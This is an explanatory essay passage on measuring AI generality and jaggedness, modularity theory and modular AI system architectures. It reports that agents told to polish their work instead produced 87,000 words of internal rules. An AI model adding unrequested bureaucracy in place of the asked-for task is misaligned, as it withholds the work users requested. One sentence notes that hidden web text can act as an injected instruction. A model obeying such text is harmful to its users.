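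Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between models' parameter counts and their general factor scores. Squaring this gives about 0.29, so a linear relationship with size would account for less than a third of the variation in those scores.

Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers try to improve on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

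Benchmark scores look about the same under either explanation. If the deep one is right, though, a high overall score is good evidence that a model will manage a kind of task its developers never considered, whereas it is little evidence of this if the contingent one is right. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

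### What a general factor does not measure

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, so it is not necessarily a part or process inside any one of them. For example, larger towns have more bakers, dentists and teachers than smaller ones, so a single factor would account for most of the variation in these numbers, even though the three jobs require different skills and are done by different people. Psychologists have argued about this in people for over a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that *g*, the general factor in human test scores, could arise simply because different tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities.

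Correlations also don't depend on how high the scores are. If three models score 80, 85 and 90 in law and 10, 11 and 12 in map reading, the correlation is 1, yet all three read maps badly. If no model can do a task, the scores on it don't vary, so the test adds nothing to the analysis. A group of models can therefore show a strong general factor even if their range of abilities is narrow.

Ilić and Gignac use "general intelligence" in the psychologists' sense, to mean this pattern of correlations, which exists among people at every level of ability. By that definition, finding general intelligence among weak models is unsurprising and isn't evidence of AGI as AI companies use the term. Ilić and Gignac still declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of their 12 tests covered spatial ability.

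Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of patterns. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. People averaged 81% on the pictures and about 44% on a version written in symbols, while the models generally did better with text. Ten models is a small sample, and the combined score on all three of the researchers' psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard average. Even so, the picture puzzles apparently measured something that the usual benchmarks had missed.

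The choice of systems matters as much as the choice of tests. All of these studies compared only language models. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own domain. AlphaZero would score near the bottom of any such index because it can't process the questions. A single number is a reasonable summary for all-purpose language models but a poor basis for classifying AI systems of every kind.

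### The jagged frontier

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks and let some of the consultants use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it completed about 12% more and worked about 25% faster. On another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, consultants with access to the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

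The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) highlights the finding that the boundary didn't follow how difficult the tasks seemed to people. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment shows the practical limit of an overall score. A consultant who knew that GPT-4 was the best model available would still not have known which of its answers to distrust.

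Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed a more detailed alternative in 2025, called ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels). It rates how demanding each task is on 18 scales, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in spatial reasoning will probably manage a task that demands 3 and 1 respectively, but fail one that demands 1 and 3, even though both tasks have the same average demand. The method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether two leading models of the time would succeed on particular tasks.

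Unlike factor analysis, ADeLe bases its scales on what the tasks require, so it can describe one model without comparing it with others. It also reveals weaknesses that all models share, which correlations can't do. But averaging the 18 scales into one number would discard the information that makes a model's profile useful.

Morris and colleagues propose keeping the average and adding a second number for unevenness. They express the model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, with a limit of about 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those results:

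$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task *i*, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the human average and standard deviation. In their two-task example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on competition mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, for an average of 0.49 and a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its average rose to 1.38 and its jaggedness fell to 0.91.

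Two tasks can only illustrate the method, but they also show a flaw in it. Full marks on both tests would give 2.50 and 1.57, because people's scores are distributed differently on each, so a model that made no mistakes would still have a jaggedness of 0.47.

### Gaps in taste and judgement

Some of the gaps have moved since 2023. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who took part in the consultant study, called OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to tell where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

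Mollick (2026) used the phrase again in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and he judged the new model "almost" there. From a single prompt, it worked out how to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and drew up a plan that he said would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether it could run the business.

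Mollick no longer saw simple errors as the main problem. When he asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he and other AI models found no major mistakes in it. But the first version was a dreary fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. A benchmark that only checked facts could have given the dreary version full marks.

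凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes a similar lapse in another of Mollick's trials. Fable and a team of agents had built 328 three-dimensional worlds of uneven quality in two days, so he told them to stop adding new ones and polish what they had. The agents responded by creating an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

These are one user's impressions of tasks he picked himself, and taste is hard to score. After the Auden project, Mollick wasn't sure whether he had found a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted.

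## What modularity means and how it is measured

A score or profile of abilities describes what a system can do, but not its parts. A single large network and a system of fifty small programs could have the same scores, but they would differ in what is usually called modularity. A system is modular to the degree that it divides into components whose parts interact strongly with each other and weakly with the parts of other components. Programmers and psychologists also use the word for other properties, and a component can have one of these properties without the rest.

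### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the classic account of strong interaction within parts and weak interaction between them. Simon observed that many kinds of complex systems, from cells to companies, consist of subsystems with subsystems of their own. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

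His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, while the thin partitions between cubicles inside a room let through a lot. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The invented numbers below are the degrees per hour by which one cubicle's temperature moves towards another's, for each degree of difference between them:

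| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.02 |
| **B1** | 0.02 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | – |

The large numbers lie in two blocks, one for each room. After two hours, a temperature difference within a room shrinks to about 2% of its original size, but the difference between the rooms' averages is still at 92%. That difference takes about 100 hours to shrink to 2%.

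Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. To predict how room B will warm up over several days, you need room A's average temperature but not the temperature of each cubicle.

Simon also argued that complex systems arise much faster if they can form from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each and whose telephones keep ringing. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora makes stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch, which takes 111 assemblies in all. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece, the chances of finishing an assembly are

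$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \ \text{(Hora)}, \qquad 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004 \ \text{(Tempus)}$$

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. The correct ratio is closer to 2,000, because Simon counted only five pieces for each of Hora's assemblies, the average number lost in an interruption, although most of the assemblies take the full ten. Hora's advantage is very large either way. But the story is about how a watch is made, and a finished watch may still stop when one gear breaks, however Hora put it together.

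### Modules that hide decisions

Another reason for programmers to care about modules is that they keep having to change their programs. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. For example, "Pride and Prejudice" also gives "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and".

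The first design has a module for each step, plus a controller. In the second, each module hides a decision that the programmers might later want to change. One module stores the lines, for instance, and the others have to request a character by its position, so nothing in them depends on how the lines are stored. Parnas called this information hiding. He then worked out which modules the programmers would have to rewrite if they changed five decisions:

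| Decision | One module per step | One module per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in the computer's main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | Sorting, output | Sorting |

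Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce identical programs once a computer had assembled them. Modularity in his sense is a property of the code that people read and edit, and may not be visible in the code that runs. He also warned that the second design, which hides more, could be much slower if built in the ordinary way, because control would pass between modules far more often. The second design could therefore be the less modular of the two if modularity were measured by counting interactions while the program runs.

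### Mental modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced a third meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine features of a mental module, including speed and automatic operation. A module is also domain-specific, meaning it handles a restricted subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. Most importantly, it is encapsulated, so it can't draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind.

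The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal apparently doesn't reach the part of the mind that judges their length. Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this way but deciding what to believe was not, since almost any fact might be relevant to a belief.

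Other researchers have since loosened the definition. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, does not require encapsulation in Fodor's sense. *Modularity in Cognition* treats functional specialisation (having a particular job) as the central idea. Because these definitions differ, two psychologists could agree on every fact about how the mind works and still disagree about whether it is modular.

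Even when researchers agree on a definition, whether a system counts as modular can depend on where they draw a module's boundary. For example, people who hear the sound "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" often hear "da". This is evidence against encapsulation if the module for understanding speech takes in only sound, but not if it takes in both sound and sight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it might.

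MYCIN's inference engine, the part that chained its rules together, fits only one of the three senses. It was modular in roughly Parnas's sense, since developers could replace the medical rules without rewriting the engine. It was not a module in Fodor's sense, because it worked equally well with rules about lungs or buildings. It also did not interact weakly with the rest of the program, because it used the rules at every step.

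A spelling checker could have the opposite combination. If it uses only its own word list, it is specialised and encapsulated. But it fails Parnas's test if other programs read that list directly from its file, because changing the file format will break them.

### The design structure matrix

Engineers often record which parts of a system rely on which in a grid called a design structure matrix. *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)* traces it to Don Steward in 1981. Each part has a row and a column, and a mark in row A, column B means A relies on B, so a change to B may force a change to A. Some engineers swap the rows and columns, as *Reading a DSM* explains. The marks can also be numbers showing how strong each relationship is, much like those in the heat table.

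*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) gives an example with six parts. A relies on B and C, B relies on D, C relies on E, and E relies on F. In the grid below, ● marks these direct dependencies and ○ marks the indirect ones that follow from them. ■ shows that each part is counted as affecting itself.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | ■ | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
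| **B** | | ■ | | ● | | |
| **C** | | | ■ | | ● | ○ |
| **D** | | | | ■ | | |
| **E** | | | | | ■ | ● |
| **F** | | | | | | ■ |

The propagation cost is the share of cells with a mark. It is the average fraction of the system that a change to one part could affect. Here it is 15 out of 36, or about 42%. If F also relied on A, then A, C, E and F would form a loop in which each relied on all the others. That single dependency would raise the propagation cost to 27 out of 36, or 75%.

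Loops like this account for much of the difference between real programs. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla web browser with a large commercial program. The two scored similarly on a standard measure of coupling between files (5.39 and 4.86). But the largest group of mutually dependent files contained 33% of the files in Mozilla and 3.5% of those in the other program. This difference wasn't visible from how the programmers had arranged the files into folders.

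An earlier paper, *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006), found that the first version of Mozilla was less modular than the Linux operating system. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to increase its modularity, and it became more modular than Linux.

### Newman's modularity score

A design structure matrix records which parts depend on each other but does not by itself sort them into modules. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, by Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan, proposes a score, Q, for any suggested grouping of the points in a network. Q is the share of links that fall within groups, minus the share expected to do so if the links were random.

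The subtraction is necessary because otherwise the best grouping would always be a single group containing everything, which puts 100% of the links inside, as *Community detection in networks* (2016) points out. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the score as

$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here *L* is the number of links in the whole network, $l_s$ is the number inside module *s*, and $d_s$ is the sum of the link counts of all points in the module. The squared term is the share of links expected inside the module if links were placed at random but every point kept the same number of links.

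Take two triangles joined by one link. There are seven links in total. Each triangle has three inside it, and the counts at its three points are 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. With each triangle as a module,

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.36$$

Now link every one of the six points to every other, and keep the same two groups of three. There are 15 links, still with three inside each group, and each point has five:

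$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{15} - \left(\frac{15}{30}\right)^2\right] = -0.1$$

The negative score means that fewer links fall within the groups than expected by chance. Leaving the network undivided gives a better score, 0, so the second network has no good division into modules. The highest possible score for two equal groups is 0.5.

Between these two cases, the score falls gradually. If there are *k* links between the triangles, the formula simplifies to

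$$Q = \frac{6}{6+k} - \frac{1}{2}$$

so a second link lowers Q from 0.36 to 0.25, a third lowers it to 0.17, and with six links it reaches zero. There is no natural point at which the network stops being modular. Fodor likewise counted a mental system as modular if it had most of his nine features to an appreciable degree.

In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, the physicist Newman tested a method for finding divisions with a high Q, using the network of friendships in an American karate club. The club had split in two after a dispute in the 1970s, and the method reproduced that split exactly. This is a good sign that Q can identify real groups, though the club was small and its two factions were unusually clear.

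### What the results depend on

Random networks can have a high Q by chance, so a high Q alone does not show that a network is modular. Researchers therefore compare a network with randomly rewired versions of itself. For example, *Young and old adult brains experience opposite effects of acute sleep restriction* compared brain networks with 1,000 randomised ones.

Q can also miss small modules in a large network. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of thirty groups, each made up of five points all linked to one another, with a single link from each group to the next. Anyone looking at a drawing of this network would see thirty modules, but that division scores 0.876, while merging neighbouring groups into fifteen pairs scores 0.888. Merging scores higher because, in such a large network, the expected number of links between two small groups is less than one, so even a single link counts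 as a surplus.

There may be no single correct level of detail. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* found four levels of modules within modules in both a computer chip and a worm's nervous system, and two or three levels in the human brain, depending on the type of scan. Simon considered it somewhat arbitrary where to stop dividing a system. An engineer drawing a diagram of a GPT-6 Astra agent could treat the model as one point or every unit in its network as a point, and the two diagrams could have very different modularity scores.

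The choice of links matters just as much. Suppose a self-driving car has an emergency-stop unit that sends one signal a year. A wiring diagram shows its connection to the brakes as a link like any other. That link is very weak if strength means information flow, but one of the strongest in the system if it means effect on the car's behaviour. *Different DSM types* therefore advises engineers to put only one type of relationship in each matrix.

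Brain researchers similarly distinguish *structural connectivity*, the physical wiring between regions, from *functional connectivity*, the tendency of their activity to rise and fall together (*Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships*). Two regions can be active together without any direct connection if both respond to a third.

Separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions either. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built small neural networks from two halves of 100 units each, with a limited number of connections between them. Each half received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves could therefore specialise in their own digits and exchange only whether each was odd or even.

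After training, Béna and Goodman measured how far each half had specialised in three ways. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. Networks with a Q of 0.35, almost the same as that of the two triangles, could have little or no specialisation. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, but the results show that a fairly high Q can't be taken as evidence that the parts do different jobs.

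### Modularity and breadth

None of these measures depends on how many tasks a system can do. Q can be calculated from a list of links, and propagation cost from a list of dependencies, without knowing what the system is for. Mozilla was still a web browser after its developers made it more modular. Watson combined more than 100 techniques but only answered quiz clues, while a single language model can write software, translate and solve mathematical problems.

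Fodor's definition comes closest to linking modularity and breadth, because a domain-specific module is narrow. But a collection of narrow modules can be broad. Carruthers and Fodor disagreed about how much of the human mind is modular, although both were describing the same wide range of human abilities.

The general factor in language models' benchmark scores also does not show how modular the models are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's different abilities could be correlated because separate modules share parts.

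## Systems assembled from separate parts

A modularity score counts the links between parts. It leaves out what travels along them and what determines which part runs next, and designs for AI systems differ most in those two respects. Six arrangements cover most of the AI systems that people have assembled from separate parts:

| Arrangement | What sets the next step | What passes between parts | Example |
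|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The designers' chosen order | Candidate answers and scores | Watson |
| Shared workspace | A scheduler that ranks waiting jobs | Hypotheses in a common store | Hearsay-II |
| Cognitive architecture | A repeated decision cycle | Symbols in working memory | Soar, ACT-R |
| Router | A trained selector | The user's request | GPT-5 at its launch |
| Tool-calling model | The language model | Tool requests and results | A coding agent |
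| Lead agent | The leading model | Written assignments and reports | Kimi K2.5's agent swarm |

### Fixed pipelines

Watson's input was a written clue. Its output was an answer with an estimate of how likely it was to be right, which determined whether Watson pressed the buzzer. Ferrucci and colleagues describe five main stages in between:

1. Question analysis parsed the clue, looked for the type of answer wanted and split up clues that contained several questions.
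2. Hypothesis generation searched stored documents and databases and extracted several hundred candidate answers.
3. Soft filtering applied cheap tests and let about 100 candidates through for closer study.
4. Evidence scoring fetched more passages about each candidate and ran more than 50 scoring programs on them.
5. Merging and ranking combined equivalent answers, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and turned all the scores into a ranking and a confidence.

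The answer to one clue was the person who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and the search found a statement that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. Programs that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but a program that compared grammatical roles gave Nixon a higher score because he was the one pardoned.

No single program could decide Watson's answer, so a good score from one could make up for a poor score from another. But if the search missed an answer, no later step could recover it. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Even with perfect scoring, Watson would have got the other 15% wrong if it had answered every clue.

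The scoring programs were easy to add or remove because they recorded their results in a common format. In 2008 the team tried the software on TREC, a research competition with simpler questions. They added components from two older systems and retrained the final ranking, which raised accuracy from about 35% to more than 60%. Finding and fitting the components took only a few weeks, and neither older system had reached 50% on its own.

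These are IBM's figures for its own system. Watson's parts were easy to replace but hard to evaluate separately. The team reported that the value of any one algorithm changed as they added others that overlapped with it, so they had to judge each change by its effect on the whole system. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years.

### Shared workspaces

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe its 1976 version in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Thirteen programs called knowledge sources read from and wrote to a common store called the blackboard, and the system did most of its work in no fixed order.

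The blackboard had levels for sounds, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a credibility rating, such as that the word "Feldman" occurred between two points in the recording. When a new entry met the conditions of one of the programs, called knowledge sources, the system queued that program, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting job seemed most useful. A promising phrase could lead one program to predict the next word and another to check the prediction against the recording.

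The knowledge sources never called one another, so researchers could add or remove them without rewriting the rest. In January 1976, the first complete set got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The modular design helped the team replace it with a very different set by September.

In one experiment, the scheduler cut the share of sentences with errors from 48% to 29% and more than halved the processing time. But it was harmful at the lowest levels because the ratings there were too inaccurate. The program that first proposed words found only about 75% of those spoken, and it typically ranked a correct word fourth or fifth among about twenty rivals. The team therefore ran the lowest levels in a fixed order, like a pipeline.

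HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon program, used one large network instead of a blackboard. Its designers compiled the permitted sentences, words and sounds into the network, and the program searched it for the path that best fitted the recording. HARPY misunderstood 5% of its test sentences, compared with 9% for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third as much computing. Hearsay-II's 9% is two sentences out of 22, so the results are weak evidence that HARPY was more accurate.

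Erman and colleagues thought HARPY's efficiency helped make it more accurate, because it could keep unlikely paths open for longer and was less likely to discard the right one. Its developers had also tuned it more thoroughly and given it better rules for how words run together. Hearsay-II's team expected a single network to have trouble with tasks that required more complicated knowledge, but acknowledged that once people know a good method for a task, building it in directly can be faster than choosing each step anew.

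### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture supplies a fixed set of memories and a fixed cycle of operation, and its users add the knowledge for each task. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which researchers mainly use to model human behaviour, and Soar, which is designed for building general AI agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the structure they share. Perception puts information about the surroundings into working memory. Procedural memory, which holds knowledge of how to act, selects one action that fits the contents of working memory. The action may change working memory, fetch a fact from long-term memory or move part of the body, and then the cycle repeats.

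In models of people, each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a separate module for planning or language, so these abilities have to come from long sequences of cycles. Learning can add facts and rules but can't change which modules exist or how they connect.

ACT-R's working memory consists of a few small buffers, and only one rule acts in each cycle. When the program looks for a fact, it favours those it has used recently or often. The standard formula for this preference, called base-level activation, is

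$$B = \ln \sum_{j} t_j^{-0.5}$$

where $t_j$ is the number of seconds since the fact's *j*th use. A fact used 4 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. One used once, 25 seconds ago, has ln(0.2), or about −1.6. If a fact's activation falls too low, ACT-R never retrieves it, so an agent can fail at a task even though the necessary fact is still in its memory.

Soar breaks each choice into smaller steps. Some rules propose actions, others compare them, and others carry out the one selected. If the rules can't settle on an action, Soar records an impasse and creates a subproblem. For example, a kitchen robot might have rules that suggest boiling water and slicing bread but none that ranks them. In the subproblem, it could work out that the water takes longer and should go first. Soar then turns that reasoning into a new rule, a process called chunking, so the same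 tie doesn't stop it again. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps the conditions the solution depended on.

An impasse in Soar shows exactly where the agent's knowledge has run out, but working on the resulting subproblem doesn't help if the agent lacks relevant knowledge for that too. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that queries a language model at such points and stores the answer as a permanent rule. This avoids repeated calls to the model, but it could also make a bad answer permanent.

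### Routers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct.

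GPT-5's router failed for part of the first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Neither the fast model nor the reasoning model had changed. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose that 30% of questions are hard and that both models get 95% of the easy ones right. On hard questions, the fast model is right 60% of the time and the reasoning model 90%. If the router sends four out of five hard questions to the reasoning model, 91.7% of all answers are correct. If it breaks and sends everything to the fast model, overall accuracy falls to 84.5%, and accuracy on hard questions falls further, from 84% to 60%.

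OpenAI also adjusted the rule for choosing between models and promised to make it clearer which one was answering, according to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025). A user who doesn't know which model answered can't tell whether a bad answer came from a weak model or a bad choice of model.

Outside specialists disagreed less about the idea than about OpenAI's execution. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reports that Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, thinks developers can upgrade one piece of such a system without retraining everything. Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said that making a router work well was "very nontrivial". He suspected that GPT-5 sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined their contradictory answers, but he couldn't confirm it.

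Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* says a likely reason is that reasoning models can take several minutes and most users don't want to wait. A router trained partly on users' preferences may therefore learn to favour speed over accuracy.

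With GPT-6, most of the choice of model has moved to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with five levels of thinking for paying customers. GPT-6 Sol handles the first four levels, and GPT-6 Astra handles the highest. ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases, such as when a customer reaches a usage limit. In 2025, OpenAI said it planned to merge the router's models into one, and Sol partly does this.

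A mixture of experts uses a similar selector inside a single network, where it chooses among sub-networks instead of complete models.

### Models that call tools

A router normally chooses before the answer begins, whereas a language model with tools can choose again after every result. The model's input is a task and a list of tools, and its final output may be text or a change to the world, such as an edited file.

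Matei Zaharia and colleagues popularised the term "compound AI system" for systems with several interacting components, including repeated calls to one model, in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024). They gave the hypothetical example of a model that solves 30% of programming contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%, while a system that generated several solutions and tested each one might reach 80%. The arithmetic is plausible. If *n* attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is right is

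$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

which for five attempts at 30% is about 83%. But real attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes, and the system also needs a test that can recognise the right solution.

Tool-calling systems fail in ways that a test of the model alone can miss. The model may choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong inputs or misread the result. A web page may also contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction from its user. Testing has to cover the harness as well. The harness can also change a score considerably, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

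### Lead agents

A lead agent splits a job into assignments, gives them to other agents and combines their reports. A prominent example is Kimi K2.5, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in January 2026. In its "agent swarm" mode, the lead agent can create up to 100 subagents, which work in parallel and make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Moonshot trained the lead agent to divide up work but kept the subagents' parameters fixed, to tell whether a success or failure was due to the lead agent's decisions.

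One problem was that the lead agent tended to do everything itself. Moonshot therefore rewarded it for creating subagents early in training, and measured speed by counting "critical steps":

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

For each stage *t*, the count of critical steps adds the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the lead agent spends 2 steps dividing a job into four searches that take 5, 6, 8 and 20 steps, the total is 22 critical steps, compared with 41 if one agent did everything in turn. Adding more subagents would not help unless the lead agent divided the longest search. Moonshot, which sells the swarm, reports that it cut completion times by a factor of 4.5 in the best case.

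Anthropic published similar results for its research product in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025). A lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague assignments led several agents to do the same search.

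*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements of agents, and its results suggest that the benefit of using several agents depends on the task. An arrangement with a central lead agent did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of the problem separately. But every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before. Delegation can also create extra work, such as the rulebook that agents wrote in Ethan Mollick's trial of Fable. Eric Drexler's proposal would extend this division of work far beyond one task by providing general abilities through many specialised AI services.

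### Two notations for combined systems

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a shorthand for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules, words or formulas. He presented six types in a 2020 lecture, published as *The Third AI Summer* (2022):

| Notation | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in and come out, with a network in between | A translation model |
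| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaZero's search |
| $\text{Neuro} \mid \text{Symbolic}$ | A network turns raw data into symbols for a reasoning program | A program that lists the objects in a picture, then answers questions about them |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | A symbolic program supplies a network's training examples | A network that learns calculus from solved problems |
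| $\text{Neuro}_{\text{Symbolic}}$ | Logical rules shape the network itself | A logic tensor network |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network contains a symbolic reasoner and calls on it | Largely a goal in 2020 |

The brackets show which part controls the other. For example, AlphaZero's search procedure calls its network, while a language model calls its calculator. The second case resembles Kautz's last type, although he meant a reasoner embedded in the network, not a separate tool. Only his first type fits GPT-5's launch design, because the router and the models it chose between were all neural.

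Michael van Bekkum and colleagues developed a more detailed notation in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021). Their diagrams use rectangles for data and symbols, hexagons for models, ovals for processes such as training or deduction, and triangles for people or other actors. Small patterns join to form larger ones. Without the shapes, MYCIN would look like this:

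$$\text{expert} \xrightarrow{\text{engineer}} \text{rules}, \qquad \text{patient's facts} + \text{rules} \xrightarrow{\text{deduce}} \text{advice}$$

Replacing the first step with "labelled cases → train → model" would describe a system that learns to give the same advice. This notation shows where each model came from and each process's input, which helps an examiner decide what to check. But the arrows don't show how much one part depends on another.

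In *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) divide systems more coarsely into single models that handle many tasks and "AI-powered AI", in which one AI algorithm designs or improves another. One of their examples is a system that learns to pick the best algorithm for a problem, much as a router picks a model.

### Three designs for a self-driving car

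Self-driving software makes it possible to compare a pipeline, a single network and a mixture of the two on the same job. Each design turns sensor readings into driving commands.

The traditional design has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Perception produces a list of nearby objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path that avoids them. Engineers can test each stage separately against known correct answers, but the later stages don't receive any information that doesn't fit the list.

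An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after a failure of this kind. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. But the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the prediction stage never identified her as crossing. Investigators could reconstruct this because the stages had left a readable record.

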